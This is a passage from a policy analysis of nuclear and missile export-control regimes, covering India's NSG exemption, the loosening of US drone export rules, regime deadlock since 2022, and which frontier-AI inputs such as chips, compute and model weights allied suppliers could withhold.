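| Separate civil from military plants and put the civil ones under IAEA safeguards | Eight more power reactors under inspection; India decides which plants are civil |
| Sign an Additional Protocol, which widens inspectors' access | Covers civil plants only |
| Continue its moratorium on nuclear tests | Nothing new; India had declared it in 1998 |
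| Refuse enrichment and reprocessing technology to states that lack it | Little; this was already its policy |
| Follow the NSG's and MTCR's guidelines | A new law in 2005 and matching control lists |
| Work for a treaty against making material for weapons | Nothing yet; no such treaty exists |

The figure of eight comes from India's separation plan, which the Ministry of External Affairs set out in *Implementation of the India-United States Joint Statement of July 18, 2005* (2006). India offered to put 14 of its 22 thermal power reactors, including those under construction, under safeguards by 2014. Four of the 14 were already under safeguards, and two were Russian reactors whose supply terms required safeguards. The real concession was therefore the other eight, which were Indian reactors of 220 MW each.

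Another eight reactors stayed closed to inspectors, as did two fast breeder reactors at Kalpakkam, a type that can produce more plutonium than it consumes. India could keep a plant off the civil list merely because it was on a militarily important site, and India retained "the sole right" to decide whether future reactors were civil. However, it agreed to shut down CIRUS, the Canadian-supplied reactor that had made the plutonium for the 1974 test.

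The Arms Control Association reported at the time that Singh had assured parliament that nothing in the joint statement limited India's nuclear weapons programme. Critics thought the deal would help that programme. Kimball (2008), who directs the association, argued that imported fuel for power reactors would free India's scarce uranium for bombs. But Ashley Tellis, who advised the American negotiators, had calculated that India had enough uranium of its own to make plutonium for more than 2,000 weapons in the eight uninspected reactors.

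Tellis's figure shows that a lack of uranium didn't cap the arsenal, but it doesn't fully answer Kimball. India's power stations needed the same uranium, so a larger arsenal would have meant less electricity. With imported fuel, India could expand its arsenal without losing electricity, whether or not it chose to.

### Three days in Vienna

The deal nearly brought down Singh's government. Its communist allies withdrew their support in July 2008, and the government survived a confidence vote by 275 to 256. The IAEA's board approved India's inspection agreement on 1 August. The exemption still needed approval from the NSG, where any one of the 45 members could block it.

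At a first meeting in August, up to 20 governments asked for conditions that the American draft did not contain. Austria, Ireland, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Norway and Switzerland led the resistance when the members met again on 4 September. They wanted members to stop trading with India if it tested another weapon, and to ban sales of enrichment and reprocessing technology to it, according to the Arms Control Association's *NSG, Congress Approve Nuclear Trade with India*. India rejected both conditions. Varadarajan (2008) reported from Vienna in *Thirty words that saved the day* that Russia and France also opposed an automatic cut-off, because they didn't want a committee to force such a decision on them.

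The objectors could point out that American rules were stricter than what Washington was proposing to the NSG. American law required nuclear trade to stop after an Indian nuclear test unless the president intervened. Two days before the meeting, a congressional committee published a statement from the Bush administration that its fuel guarantees would not protect India from the consequences of a test. New Zealand and Ireland asked why the NSG should accept weaker conditions than the United States did.

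At the suggestion of German diplomats, India's foreign minister, Pranab Mukherjee, restated India's policies for the members on 5 September. *Statement by External Affairs Minister of India Shri Pranab Mukherjee* (2008) reaffirmed the "voluntary, unilateral moratorium" on testing and promised that India would not spread enrichment or reprocessing technology. Almost all of this was existing policy, but the members could now refer to it. The Nuclear Suppliers Group's *INFCIRC/734* (2008) bases the exemption on India's commitments "as reiterated by India on September 5, 2008". The objectors could therefore claim that the exemption depended on the moratorium, while India could claim to have accepted no new condition.

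The members kept the paragraphs of their guidelines that call for restraint in enrichment and reprocessing sales, but did not ban these sales. Washington had persuaded some objectors that a separate rule would soon exclude all states outside the NPT. A diplomat also told Varadarajan (2008) that members had given assurances that none currently intended to sell India this technology.

Diplomatic pressure won over the last holdouts. Condoleezza Rice, the American secretary of state, made at least two dozen calls over two days, according to the press report *Atomic Club Votes to End Restrictions on India*. New Zealand, Ireland, Austria and China were still undecided at two in the morning on 6 September, but all four had agreed by eleven. One diplomat told Reuters that nobody clapped when the members adopted the exemption, and that "a lot of us felt pressured".

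China did not use its veto, but its part in the decision is unclear. Bush reportedly telephoned President Hu Jintao before the last day, and Pacific Forum (2019) reports that the Chinese delegation then stayed away. But Kimball lists China among the countries that made statements after the decision.

Some reluctant members also saw benefits in the exemption. In a statement published by Scoop, *Nuclear Suppliers Group approves Indian exemption* (2008), New Zealand minister Phil Goff acknowledged that the exemption would bring India's civil nuclear industry under inspection and that India had not passed weapons technology to other countries.

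The compromise did not settle whether an Indian nuclear test would end the trade. New Zealand declared that a test would make the exemption "null and void", and Japan said the logical consequence would be to end trade. The exemption itself requires only that members meet if one of them thinks circumstances call for it. Each country may stop its own sales, but a collective cut-off needs consensus, so Russia or France alone could block it. Lewis (2008), an American arms control analyst, wrote that either India or the suppliers had misunderstood the pledge and that he was not eager to find out which. India has not tested since, so the question remains unresolved.

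### Three regimes let India in

India joined the MTCR in June 2016, after Italy dropped its objection. In the early 1990s India had lost a Russian rocket-engine contract because of American pressure based on the regime's rules. As a member, it could help write those rules. It was also allowed to keep its long-range missiles, although Washington had once demanded that new members give theirs up.

Membership soon had a practical benefit. India and Russia jointly build the BrahMos cruise missile, and had kept its range just under the regime's 300 km threshold. In 2017 they tested a version that could fly about 450 km. Russia was evidently more willing to cooperate with India once India was a member.

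The Wassenaar Arrangement admitted India in December 2017, and the Australia Group followed in January 2018. These admissions show that many suppliers had come to regard India as a responsible exporter. They are a weaker guide to India's chances in the NSG, because China belongs to none of the other three regimes and so could not block India's entry to them.

### China's conditions and Pakistan's claim

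India formally applied to the NSG in May 2016, and Pakistan applied about a week later. At the group's meeting in Seoul that June, Wang Qun, head of arms control at China's foreign ministry, insisted that applicants must have signed the NPT. "This is a pillar, not something that China set," Wang said, according to The Express Tribune (2016).

The NSG's history doesn't support a strict rule that members must first join the NPT, since France, Argentina and Brazil all entered the group before doing so. China's case is stronger when it rests on how India differs from these countries. Argentina and Brazil had no nuclear weapons and had opened all their plants to inspectors, while France met the NPT's definition of a nuclear-weapon state. India would be the first member with nuclear weapons that the treaty does not recognise.

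By November China had moved to a two-step process, in which members would first agree on a formula for all states outside the NPT, then consider individual applications. *NSG Launches Two-Step Intergovernmental Process* (2016), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, welcomed the start of these talks. This differed from Wang's position in June. If applicants have to sign the NPT, India can't join without giving up its weapons, but a formula for non-signatories could admit India and probably Pakistan.

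China seems to have had motives besides protecting the NPT. *India, the NSG, and the Chinese Impasse* (2016), published by the Indian defence institute IDSA, notes that China tied India's membership to Pakistan's and raised fears of a strategic imbalance in South Asia. IDSA is hardly neutral, but China has sold reactors to Pakistan, which has not signed the NPT either, so it is hard to believe that the treaty was China's only concern.

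China also wasn't alone in wanting admission criteria. The Express Tribune reported that 47 of the 48 members supported India in Seoul, but *Politics of the Nuclear Suppliers Group*, by the Pakistani analyst Saima Aman Sial (2016), lists twelve members that reportedly wanted common criteria first, including Brazil, Ireland, Switzerland and Russia. Both counts could be partly right, since a government can favour India's admission and still want criteria. The Arms Control Association reports that several other states joined China in calling for NPT membership to be a key criterion, which is probably closer to the truth than either a single holdout or a dozen firm opponents.

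Pakistan has a good case for common criteria. Like India, it has nuclear weapons and power reactors, and it follows the NSG's export guidelines. Sial adds that India turned down Pakistan's August 2016 offer of a joint commitment not to test nuclear weapons. Pakistan had a further reason to apply quickly, because India would gain a veto over Pakistan's admission if it entered first.

Even if Nuclear Suppliers Group members applied the same criteria to India and Pakistan, they could reasonably reject Pakistan because Abdul Qadeer Khan sold its centrifuge technology.

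The United States had less leverage in 2016 than in 2008, as The News' *Balancing non-proliferation and commercial interest* argues. It was also asking for more, because members can in principle withdraw an exemption but cannot take away the veto that comes with membership. CAPSS (2026), an Indian air power institute, was still listing China and some European states in January 2026 as opponents of India's bid.

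### India's nuclear trade in 2026

The exemption mainly brought India uranium. By April 2026 India was importing fuel for 16 reactors. On 9 July 2026 India and Australia announced that they had settled the administrative arrangement for the nuclear agreement they signed in 2014. Australia has about 28 percent of the world's uranium, according to *Australia Finally Agrees to Sell Uranium to India After 12 Years* (Dutta, 2026). The arrangement opens a large source of fuel, but it came almost 18 years after the exemption, which allowed suppliers to sell to India but did not oblige them to.

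India had aimed for 20 GW of nuclear capacity by 2020, but its capacity grew only from about 4 GW in 2007 to 8.8 GW in 2026. The shortfall was partly due to a 2010 Indian law that let a plant's operator sue the supplier of faulty equipment after an accident, which discouraged foreign companies. By the end of 2025 no American or French company had built a reactor in India under the exemption.

In December 2025 parliament passed the SHANTI Act, which opened nuclear power to private companies and replaced the 2010 law and the Atomic Energy Act of 1962, according to India Gazette's *India needs green bonds, blended finance and export credit support*. The new law caps suppliers' liability. In August 2026 the government published draft rules that would let private developers use foreign reactor designs with an operating record abroad, according to *India opens nuclear sector to proven foreign technology*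 (2026), a Reuters report in The Express Tribune.

India now wants 100 GW of nuclear capacity by 2047. Capacity would have to grow about 12 percent a year, compared with about 4 percent since 2007. The new rules remove one obstacle, but reactors would still be expensive.

India's own technology has also advanced. At the UN in October 2026, an Indian delegate said the breeder reactor at Kalpakkam had achieved a self-sustaining chain reaction, according to the Free Press Journal's *India Deepens Nuclear Science Cooperation With Global South As 'Vishwa Bandhu'* (2026). In 2006, India had refused to put its breeder programme under safeguards.

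India's bid to join the Nuclear Suppliers Group has moved much less. In a joint statement in June 2026, Slovakia reaffirmed its "constructive approach" to India's admission. India Gazette's *Slovakia reaffirms constructive approach for India Nuclear Suppliers Group membership* reports this as support, though the quoted phrase is more cautious. Even an explicit endorsement would have changed little, because India needs every member's agreement.

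### What membership would still add

CAPSS lists three Indian aims: strategic legitimacy, advanced technology and energy security. The exemption already lets India buy reactors and fuel, so NSG membership would do little for its energy supply. Membership also would not make India a recognised nuclear power under the NPT. In practice, it would mainly give India a say in the group's rules.

The group's decisions in 2011 show how much membership can matter. The exemption had left sales of enrichment and reprocessing technology to India subject to the group's ordinary guidelines. Members then rewrote those guidelines to require that buyers of this technology belong to the NPT, which shut India out. Brazil and Argentina, as members, got wording that suited them in the same negotiation. Under the exemption, the group's chair is requested to consult India about rule changes, but India has no vote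 on them.

If India joined now, the 2011 rule would remain, because other members could block its repeal. But India could stop further changes it disliked, and it could veto any attempt to withdraw its exemption instead of relying on Russia or France. It would also receive the members' refusal notices.

### Did the group last because it bent?

Defenders of the exemption can argue that the old ban no longer served its purpose, that major suppliers were going to sell to India anyway, and that India offered something useful in return. On this view, waiving the rule once allowed the group to keep applying it to everyone else.

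The first premise is partly true. Suppliers could not take away the weapons India had already tested by withholding nuclear exports in 2008. But India was short of uranium and wanted foreign reactors, so the ban still hurt India. Suppliers gave up leverage, even if they had little hope of using it to disarm India.

Russia's fuel shipments to Tarapur give the second premise some support, but under pressure Russia had suspended them until the United States also decided to trade with India. The rule was therefore in danger largely because the United States, its strongest defender, had changed its position, and the group accommodated Washington at least as much as India.

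The third premise holds up better. India brought its Additional Protocol into force in 2014, put the promised 14 reactors under safeguards and hasn't tested a weapon. Much of what it promised was already its policy, so the exemption can't fully explain this record. People can also reasonably disagree over whether the gain justified the exemption. Eighteen senior non-proliferation experts opposed Indian membership in 2016 because they thought another exception would weaken the regime, while a commentary from CFR, an American think tank, judged India's legal changes a net benefit.

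Even if all three premises were true, they wouldn't show that the NSG survived because of the exemption. No major supplier is known to have threatened to leave if the others refused it. The group still meets and no member has left over India, so it has survived a large exception to its main rule. At a workshop in 2011, Hibbs found experts and officials divided over whether India was a "singular exception" or the start of a policy of bringing in every supplier. No other country has received an exemption, so "singular exception" looks like the better description so far.

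### Did defiance pay?

The opposite reading is that other countries learned from India to ignore the rules and wait for a reward. This is mostly right about India itself. It carried out nuclear tests in 1974 and 1998, refused to join the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and still got nuclear trade while keeping its weapons, which counts as a side deal in Verdier's model.

But India waited 34 years for the reward, and a government thinking of copying it couldn't count on getting the same. If that government discounts future benefits by 5 percent a year, trade that begins in 34 years is worth 19 percent of what it would be worth today. If the chance of getting it is only one in three, since India got an exemption and Pakistan and Israel didn't, the value falls to about 6 percent. This estimate is crude, but few governments would build a bomb to get a reactor sale decades later. They would build one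 for security, and might then hope that suppliers would exempt them.

Few other countries could expect the exemption India got. India was a huge potential market for reactors and, unlike Pakistan, had a clean record as an exporter of nuclear technology. Its record as a buyer was much worse, since it had promised to use a Canadian-supplied reactor peacefully and then used it to make a bomb. Above all, Washington wanted India as a counterweight to China. Stephen Smith, then Australia's foreign minister, attributed the exemption to India's rise as a global power and doubted that the group would have approved one for any other country.

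Later requests support Smith. Israel cited India's deal as a precedent when it sought an exemption to build a power reactor, but didn't get one. Pakistan asked the United States for a similar agreement, and in 2010 Hillary Clinton, then secretary of state, replied that Pakistan's proliferation history raised "red flags".

Pakistan got reactors from China instead. BASIC's *Getting to Zero Update* (2008) reported that soon after the exemption, Pakistan announced that China would help it build two more. China completed those at Chashma, then two much larger ones at Karachi in 2021 and 2022, and began a fifth at the end of 2024. The completed plants are all under IAEA inspection, so China can argue that it meets its NPT obligations. Its defence under the NSG's rules is that an older agreement covers the sales, which gets harder to accept with every new reactor.

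The exemption for India probably didn't cause these sales. China had built one reactor at Chashma and agreed to supply a second before it joined the NSG in 2004. But the exemption made the sales harder to condemn, because Washington had just opened nuclear trade to its own partner outside the NPT. Hibbs reports that some participants in the 2011 workshop thought stopping such a small trade wasn't worth the effort of negotiating criteria for a Pakistani exemption. China therefore went ahead without asking for one.

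Together, India's and Pakistan's cases damage the rule more than India's alone. Both countries now buy reactors or fuel while keeping nuclear weapons outside the treaty, and Pakistan does so despite the Khan network. Other governments could reasonably conclude that a powerful supplier's support matters more than good conduct. Even such support doesn't guarantee an exemption, since Israel had a powerful ally that never pushed one through.

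States that kept their commitments have the strongest complaint about India's treatment. South Africa dismantled its nuclear weapons and must let inspectors into all its nuclear plants, while India can import fuel and keep eight of its older reactors closed to inspectors. A country that disarmed could now make Jaswant Singh's charge of "nuclear apartheid" against a system that privileges India.

This unfairness has not yet driven any state out of the treaty. The last to announce its withdrawal was North Korea in 2003, five years before the exemption. Most parties had reasons to stay that were unrelated to India, such as an ally's protection or a wish to keep their neighbours from getting nuclear weapons. The unfairness is more likely to matter when suppliers ask these states for new commitments. Brazil, for example, still hasn't accepted the Additional Protocol, and it has less reason to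 accept wider inspections of all its plants when India accepted them only at plants it chose.

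## How the regimes have weakened

A supplier regime erodes when its members stop meeting, stop applying its lists or can no longer change its rules, or when no state wants to join. By these measures, the Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR) has eroded more than the Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG). MTCR members did not hold their most recent plenaries, and the United States no longer applies the regime's strictest rule to many drones. NSG members still meet and amend their lists, though they can't agree on a public statement. Both regimes still have applicants.

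A regime can weaken when sellers outside it supply the goods it controls, members reinterpret its rules to suit their own sales, technology advances beyond its control lists, or members deadlock. The states that the regimes constrain have contributed to some of this, but suppliers have done most of the damage.

### Sellers outside the regimes

When an outsider sells what members refuse to sell, a regime becomes less effective but not necessarily less durable, because its members can keep meeting and refusing sales. Its durability depends on how they respond. The Nuclear Suppliers Group tightened its rules after an outsider sold nuclear technology, but the United States, the most powerful member of the Missile Technology Control Regime, loosened its own rules after another outsider sold drones.

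From about 1987 Abdul Qadeer Khan, the head of Pakistan's enrichment programme, used the same kind of contacts that had supplied Pakistan to sell centrifuge technology to Iran, and later to North Korea and Libya. Libya ordered parts for 10,000 centrifuges. A trading company in Dubai handled orders, a factory in Malaysia made thousands of components, Turkish workshops supplied electrical parts, and a South African firm built pipework. Malaysia and the United Arab Emirates did not belong to the NSG, but South Africa had joined in 1995 and Turkey in 2000.

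A.Q. Khan's network is the clearest case of a constrained state undermining a regime. But Khan learned to evade the controls because suppliers had refused to sell to Pakistan, and companies in member states helped him. His exposure led to stricter rules. He confessed on television in February 2004, and within four months the UN Security Council had adopted Resolution 1540 and NSG members had agreed on catch-all controls.

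North Korea copied Soviet-designed Scuds that it had obtained from Egypt, and sold about a hundred of the copies to Iran in 1987 and 1988, just as the MTCR was starting. It later sold missiles to Syria, Libya and Pakistan. In December 2002 the Spanish navy stopped a ship taking 15 North Korean Scuds to Yemen, but the United States let the cargo go because no law forbade the sale.

More recently, North Korea has sold ballistic missiles to Russia, an MTCR member. According to the EEAS, EU-funded investigators helped confirm that Russia had fired North Korean ballistic missiles at Ukraine, which is also a member. Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs reports in *The Hague Code of Conduct against Ballistic Missile Proliferation (HCOC)* (2026) that Japan told other governments in May that these missiles had caused significant damage. Russia's purchase violates UN sanctions that Russia voted for,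 but it doesn't violate the MTCR's guidelines, which only restrict what members export.

China's armed drones did more to change how members behave. The political scientists Michael Horowitz, Joshua Schwartz and Matthew Fuhrmann compiled data on which countries acquired armed drones between 1994 and 2019. Only three countries acquired them in the 17 years before China began exporting them in 2011. Another 18 did so by 2019, an average of two a year, and 11 of those bought from China. After China entered the market, autocracies became much more likely than democracies to acquire armed drones.

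The timing suggests that China's exports mattered a great deal, but drones were also getting cheaper and governments had watched the United States use them in several wars. Seven of the 18 countries got their drones without buying from China.

Chinese membership of the MTCR might not have prevented these sales. The CH-4, one of China's most popular armed drones, carries about 345 kg, well under the 500 kg threshold for Category I, so a member could have approved its export case by case. Turkey, a member since 1997, has sold its smaller Bayraktar TB2 to more than 30 countries under the same rules. Some sales probably involved larger drones. *U.S.-Proposed Missile Technology Control Regime Changes* (2025), by the US Congressional Research Service, cites press and expert reports that China and the United Arab Emirates have exported Category I drones. An Emirati official told the Service in 2018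 that the country neither made nor exported any.

### Washington's drone rules

The MTCR's drone rules made it harder for the United States to sell its best-known armed drone, the Reaper, which belongs in Category I. The Congressional Research Service lists France, Italy, Germany and Britain, all MTCR members, as buyers of American drones in this category. Other governments that wanted one faced the strong presumption of denial, and could buy from China instead.

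The United States first tried to change the rule by agreement. It presented a paper to the other members in 2017, proposed in March 2018 to move drones below a certain maximum speed into Category II, and then revised the proposal several times to meet objections. The proposals failed to gain consensus, and the United States acted alone (Alberque and Wright 2021, *Revitalizing the Missile Technology Control Regime*). On 24 July 2020 the Trump administration announced that it would treat selected Category I drones that cannot fly faster than 800 km/h as if they were in Category II. American officials no longer had to start from a presumption of denial when considering exports of these drones.

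The case for the change is reasonable. A slow drone is fairly easy to shoot down, and a manned bomber, which the regime doesn't cover, would usually be a better way to deliver a nuclear weapon. RAND reports from 2014 and 2018 also played down the risk that buyers would turn drones into cruise missiles. But the other members had considered the proposal for more than two years without accepting it. If one government overrides them because it is confident in its own argument, members have little basis for objecting when another member does the same.

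Members had read the rules generously for their own exporters before 2020. In the late 1990s Britain and France agreed to sell the Black Shaheen cruise missile to the United Arab Emirates, although American officials thought it belonged in Category I. The 2020 change went further because it covered a whole class of drones and the American government announced it as policy.

President Biden kept the policy, and Washington has since relaxed its controls in several more steps:

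| Date | Change | Drones affected |
|---|---|---|
| July 2020 | Category II treatment, so no presumption of denial | Selected large drones slower than 800 km/h |
| September 2025 | Review of sales on much the same basis as fighter aircraft | Military drones, apparently at any speed |
| January 2026 | Licence exception for exports to certain allies and partners | Some civil drones |
| August 2026 | National security threshold raised from 30 minutes of flight to three hours | Civil and dual-use drones |

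According to *US reinterprets arms control pact to ease military drone exports* (Gordon, 2025), the September 2025 change, which Secretary of State Marco Rubio approved, put drones in the same position as F-16s. Officials now decide each sale under the general American policy on conventional arms, in which non-proliferation is one consideration. *U.S. Reinterprets MTCR Rules to Fast Track Drone Sales* (Kuramitsu, 2025) cites a Reuters report that this could allow the sale of more than 100 Reapers to Saudi Arabia. The Reaper flies at less than 500 km/h, so the 2020 policy already allowed officials to exempt it from the presumption of denial. If the Saudi sale still needed another change five years later, American officials had probably been more cautious than the 2020 policy required.

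The State Department said that the MTCR was still an important part of American security policy. But Kuramitsu reports that an unnamed official told Reuters the aim was for American drones to lead a market that Turkey, a fellow MTCR member, and China would otherwise dominate. Saudi Arabia, the constrained state in this case, wanted the drones and would pay for them, but a supplier, the United States, made the decision. Meanwhile the United States had been withholding large drones from Ukraine, an MTCR member at war, for fear that Russia would capture the technology.

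Loosening the drone rules may matter more for the precedent it sets than for the drones themselves. The Congressional Research Service reports a 2018 warning by Vann Van Diepen, a former State Department official, that looser drone rules could legitimise a later decision to relax controls on conventionally armed cruise and ballistic missiles. Exporters could make much the same case for these missiles as for drones, since armies increasingly use the missiles in ordinary wars. No member has yet announced such a policy.

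The two steps in 2026 were less radical and concerned a different set of controls. In January the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) allowed exporters to send certain civil drones to close partners without individual licences, as long as they gave notice of the shipments and reported them. These included drones that can fly for 30 to 60 minutes and some that can reach 300 km with a light payload (Barker, *BIS Streamlines Licensing Requirements for Certain Civil UAV Exports*, 2026). In August the bureau raised the flight-time threshold and dropped a test of how well drones handle gusts of wind (Cassidy Levy Kent, *BIS Further Eases Export Controls for Drones*, 2026). The flight-time and wind tests came from the Wassenaar Arrangement's list, not the MTCR's. The bureau also kept its controls on military buyers and tightened those on exports to certain countries,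 mainly ones under sanctions or embargoes.

### Technology that outgrows the lists

The official reason for the August rule was that technology had advanced. Steptoe's *Critical Updates to Certain US Export Controls for UAVs* (2026) explains that the rule relaxed controls on some items that officials once treated as sensitive but that are now available worldwide. According to CPM Defence Network's *Die USA wollen die Drohnen-Exporte stärken* (2026), hobbyists can now get technology that only specialised manufacturers used to have. An exporter that refuses to sell such technology loses the sale, while the buyer can get much the same thing elsewhere.

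China revised its own rules two months later. From 18 November 2026, exporters there need a licence for certain drones, autopilots and engines, according to Xinhua's *China optimizes, adjusts export control measures for some drone-related items* (2026). Chen's *China updates UAV export controls covering 3-hour endurance* (2026) describes the change as stricter for some higher-risk items and looser for products that have become common in civilian use. China belongs to neither the MTCR nor Wassenaar, yet its new rules also use three hours of flight as a threshold. Two rival suppliers can evidently adopt similar controls without belonging to the same regime, although China licenses exports by its own judgement and promises to approve any application that meets its requirements.

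The spread of cruise missiles is a more serious problem. According to Alberque and Wright, only the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union had them in 1987, while 23 states and one armed group had them by 2021. They do not list the 23 states, so nobody can update the figure exactly. Ukraine, which received British and French cruise missiles in 2023, and Japan, which has bought American Tomahawks, would bring the number of states to 25 if neither was already included.

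Small jet engines, precision guidance and solid rocket fuel all became easier to master over these years. But members also supplied cruise missiles to one another and to friendly states, so technology doesn't explain the whole increase in owners. Counting owners also gives the same weight to a state that bought a few short-range missiles from an ally and a state that can build long-range missiles at home, though the second would matter much more to a regime trying to limit production.

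The 500 kg threshold also misses some of the weapons that matter most in today's wars. Iran's Shahed-136, a drone that destroys itself on its target, carries roughly 50 kg but can fly well over 1,000 km. Its range puts it only in the less restricted Category II. Russia first bought these drones from Iran and then built thousands of its own. According to the EEAS, investigators with EU support have traced the supply chains of components in Russian, Iranian and North Korean weapons. Many such components are ordinary commercial electronics, and adding them to a control list would burden a vast amount of harmless trade.

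The MTCR's founders wanted to stop missiles that could carry a nuclear weapon, and a Shahed can't carry one. The threshold is therefore less outdated than it looks, but it doesn't address most of the damage that missiles and drones now do.

Nuclear technology has changed more slowly. According to Tropepi, NSG members finished a five-year review of enrichment technology and commercial practice in 2024 and concluded that their special arrangements for enrichment exports needed no changes. Those arrangements still may not stop a determined state. If Kemp is right that almost any country can build a basic centrifuge on its own, this weakness dates from the 1960s and updating the control list won't fix it.

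### Deadlock since 2022

Russia was chairing the MTCR in February 2022 when it invaded Ukraine, another member, and fired missiles at it. Members had met in Sochi the previous October, and the plenary statement that Murphy (2021) posted names a Russian ambassador, Grigory Mashkov, as chair until the next plenary.

Members still held plenaries in 2022 and 2023, after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. But SIPRI judged at the end of 2022 that the war had disrupted the MTCR's decision-making far more than any earlier conflict between members. It also described a stalemate over admitting new members that had begun long before the invasion, so the war can't explain all of the paralysis.

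The worst trouble started when the members ran out of agreed chairs and had to choose again. They had struggled to find volunteers before the war, and in 2019 they solved the problem temporarily by agreeing on three successive chairs until 2023, as Alberque and Wright report. The members still met during the war while the succession was settled. They held no plenary in 2024, according to the EEAS, and the dispute over the chairmanship then prevented one in 2025. The regime issued no public statements in either year.

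Russia and Ukraine both belong to the NSG, and Russian troops seized Ukraine's Zaporizhzhia nuclear power station in March 2022. The members met in Warsaw that June but could not agree on a public statement. The plenaries of 2024 and 2025 also ended without one, according to the EEAS, and Argentina is filling in as chair because the members cannot agree on the next one.

A missing statement is weak evidence of erosion because the group can work without one. Members adopted changes to the nuclear lists after each plenary from 2023 to 2025. Tropepi also reports that they held a workshop with industry in 2024 and a seminar for African states in 2025, and agreed to update the group's official history before the NPT conference in 2026. Members seem to disagree most over anything that would require a common political position. Russia and the states that support Ukraine can still agree on technical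 matters, perhaps because neither side gains when the lists define an item such as a turboexpander badly.

Comparison with other regimes suggests that Russia's membership makes agreement harder but not impossible. The Australia Group (2026), which covers chemical and biological weapons and does not include Russia, held its plenary in Paris in June and published a statement. Wassenaar includes Russia, but its members still agreed in 2024 on new controls for sub-orbital spacecraft and advanced 3D printing, according to the EEAS. The regimes also differ in subject and history, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of one country.

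The regimes' own members caused the deadlock, not the states the regimes were meant to constrain. This partly fits Gheorghe's prediction that rivalry among several great powers would weaken control of the market, although technical cooperation has survived better than her theory suggests.

### Controls in smaller groups

When consensus fails, some governments adopt the blocked controls without the regimes. Several EU countries put emerging technologies on their national control lists after other regime members held up proposals. Rules then differed within the EU's single market, and exporters could look for the most lenient country. In January 2024 the European Commission proposed common EU controls on these technologies, and in June 2025 the member states agreed that such controls were feasible and necessary.

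The Commission adopted the resulting list on 8 September 2025 and published it in November. According to the University of Liège (2025), it combines decisions that the regimes took in 2024 with controls that EU governments supported but the regimes had not unanimously agreed. The items include quantum computers and some equipment for making semiconductors. Most would belong on Wassenaar's list rather than those of the nuclear and missile regimes, but the same method could work for nuclear and missile items, because neither Russia nor any other outsider can veto an EU regulation.

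The United States, Britain, Japan and others have introduced similar controls on many of the same technologies. Such controls work well if the participating countries make nearly all of the product. For missiles or drones, a group without China, Russia, Turkey and Iran would leave buyers plenty of alternatives. Small groups also lack the regimes' wider system of refusal notices, so an outside supplier may never learn that a group member has refused a suspicious buyer.

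These arrangements also make the old complaint about legitimacy harder to answer. The EEAS rejects China's General Assembly resolution on peaceful uses as an attempt, based on misinformation, to undermine export controls, and says that governments refuse a sale only after assessing its risk. But suppliers could once point out that governments as different as the United States, Russia, Brazil and South Africa had agreed to the lists. They can't say this of a list that one group of allies adopted on its own because other members objected.

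### What consensus protects

The consensus rule stops members from adding controls, but it also stops them from removing any, which is a reason to keep it. The United States spent about three years trying to rewrite the MTCR's drone rules and failed, so the guidelines still apply the strong presumption of denial to every large drone, at any speed. Other members can cite the presumption when they refuse a sale, and a future American government could return to it without anyone's permission. If a majority had been able to approve the American proposal, the presumption might have disappeared for everyone.

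This protection covers only the text of the rules, so it could not stop the United States from loosening the rule in practice. It also does not guarantee that members will resist pressure, as the NSG's exemption for India showed. But it forces a member that departs from the rules to do so openly and under its own name, which gives the other members a specific act to object to.

SIPRI, like the Arms Control Association, suggests that the MTCR consider majority votes on a limited set of decisions. Some members would resist anything broader because EU countries hold 18 of the MTCR's 35 seats and 27 of the NSG's 48, enough to decide every question alone under simple majority voting. A two-thirds rule would require 24 votes in the MTCR and 32 in the NSG, so EU countries would need only six more votes in the first and five more in the second. Russia could lose any vote to Ukraine's supporters under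 either rule, so it would have little reason to agree. Using either rule only to choose a chair would threaten Russia's interests much less, and would deal with the dispute that has kept the MTCR from meeting.

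## Which inputs to frontier AI suppliers could withhold

A few allied countries supply most of what a company needs to build frontier AI, meaning the most capable AI systems at any given time. They could therefore restrict frontier AI on their own more easily than they could restrict drones.

Building a frontier AI system starts with machines that print circuits on silicon. Chipmakers use them to make processors, which companies install by the thousand in data centres and often rent out. A developer uses this processing power, or compute, to train a model. Training produces a file of numbers called weights. Most customers use the model over the internet without receiving the file. Every stage also depends on research knowledge, such as how to select training data. The table compares these inputs with enriched uranium and rocket stages. The substitute times for uranium come from the centrifuge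 programmes Kemp studied, and those for rocket stages come from the French, Japanese and Indian cryogenic engines.

| | Main suppliers | Detection | Copying | Time to build a substitute | Civilian value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enriched uranium | Four large commercial producers | Inspectors can measure it, but small plants are hard to find | Impossible | 2–6 years for a centrifuge, longer for a plant | Reactor fuel |
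| Rocket stages | About a dozen countries | Easy once a rocket flies | Hard, even with drawings | 6–20 years for a cryogenic engine | Satellite launches |
| Chipmaking machines | One company for the most advanced | Easy: few and very large | Very hard | China unlikely to succeed before 2030 | Most modern electronics |
| Advanced AI chips | A handful of companies | Easy in large data centres, hard in small shipments | Very hard | China's best are 3–4 years behind | High |
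| Rented compute | Five companies own most of it | Providers keep records | Impossible | About 2 years for a very large site, given the chips | High |
| Model weights | A few companies at the frontier | Very hard | Trivial | Months | High |
| Access to models | The same few companies | Providers can monitor use | Partial | Months | High |
| Research knowledge | Many researchers and companies | Very hard | Easy once published | Varies widely | High |

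Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, likens AI training to uranium enrichment because each needs an input that is hard to produce and that governments could regulate. The analogy fits the process but not the product, because a reactor uses up its fuel and a country that wants more has to enrich more, while anyone with a copy of a model's weights can make another for almost nothing.

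The greater an input's civilian value, the more a refusal harms a buyer with no dangerous plans. This makes AI chips awkward to withhold, because the same chip can run a hospital's software or train a frontier model. But suppliers could leave most electronics unrestricted. Belfield and co-authors estimated that the most advanced AI chips were less than 1 percent of high-end chips and about one in 400,000 of all chips.

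### A short supply chain

Belfield counts between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide for each dual-use good that the Nuclear Suppliers Group controls, whereas many steps in the AI supply chain have between one and three. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the most advanced chip-printing machines, and TSMC in Taiwan makes most of the best processors. Belfield places the crucial companies in the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea, so an agreement would need far fewer governments than the NSG's 48. Belfield's count dates from 2024, but Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, still describes chip production as extremely concentrated.

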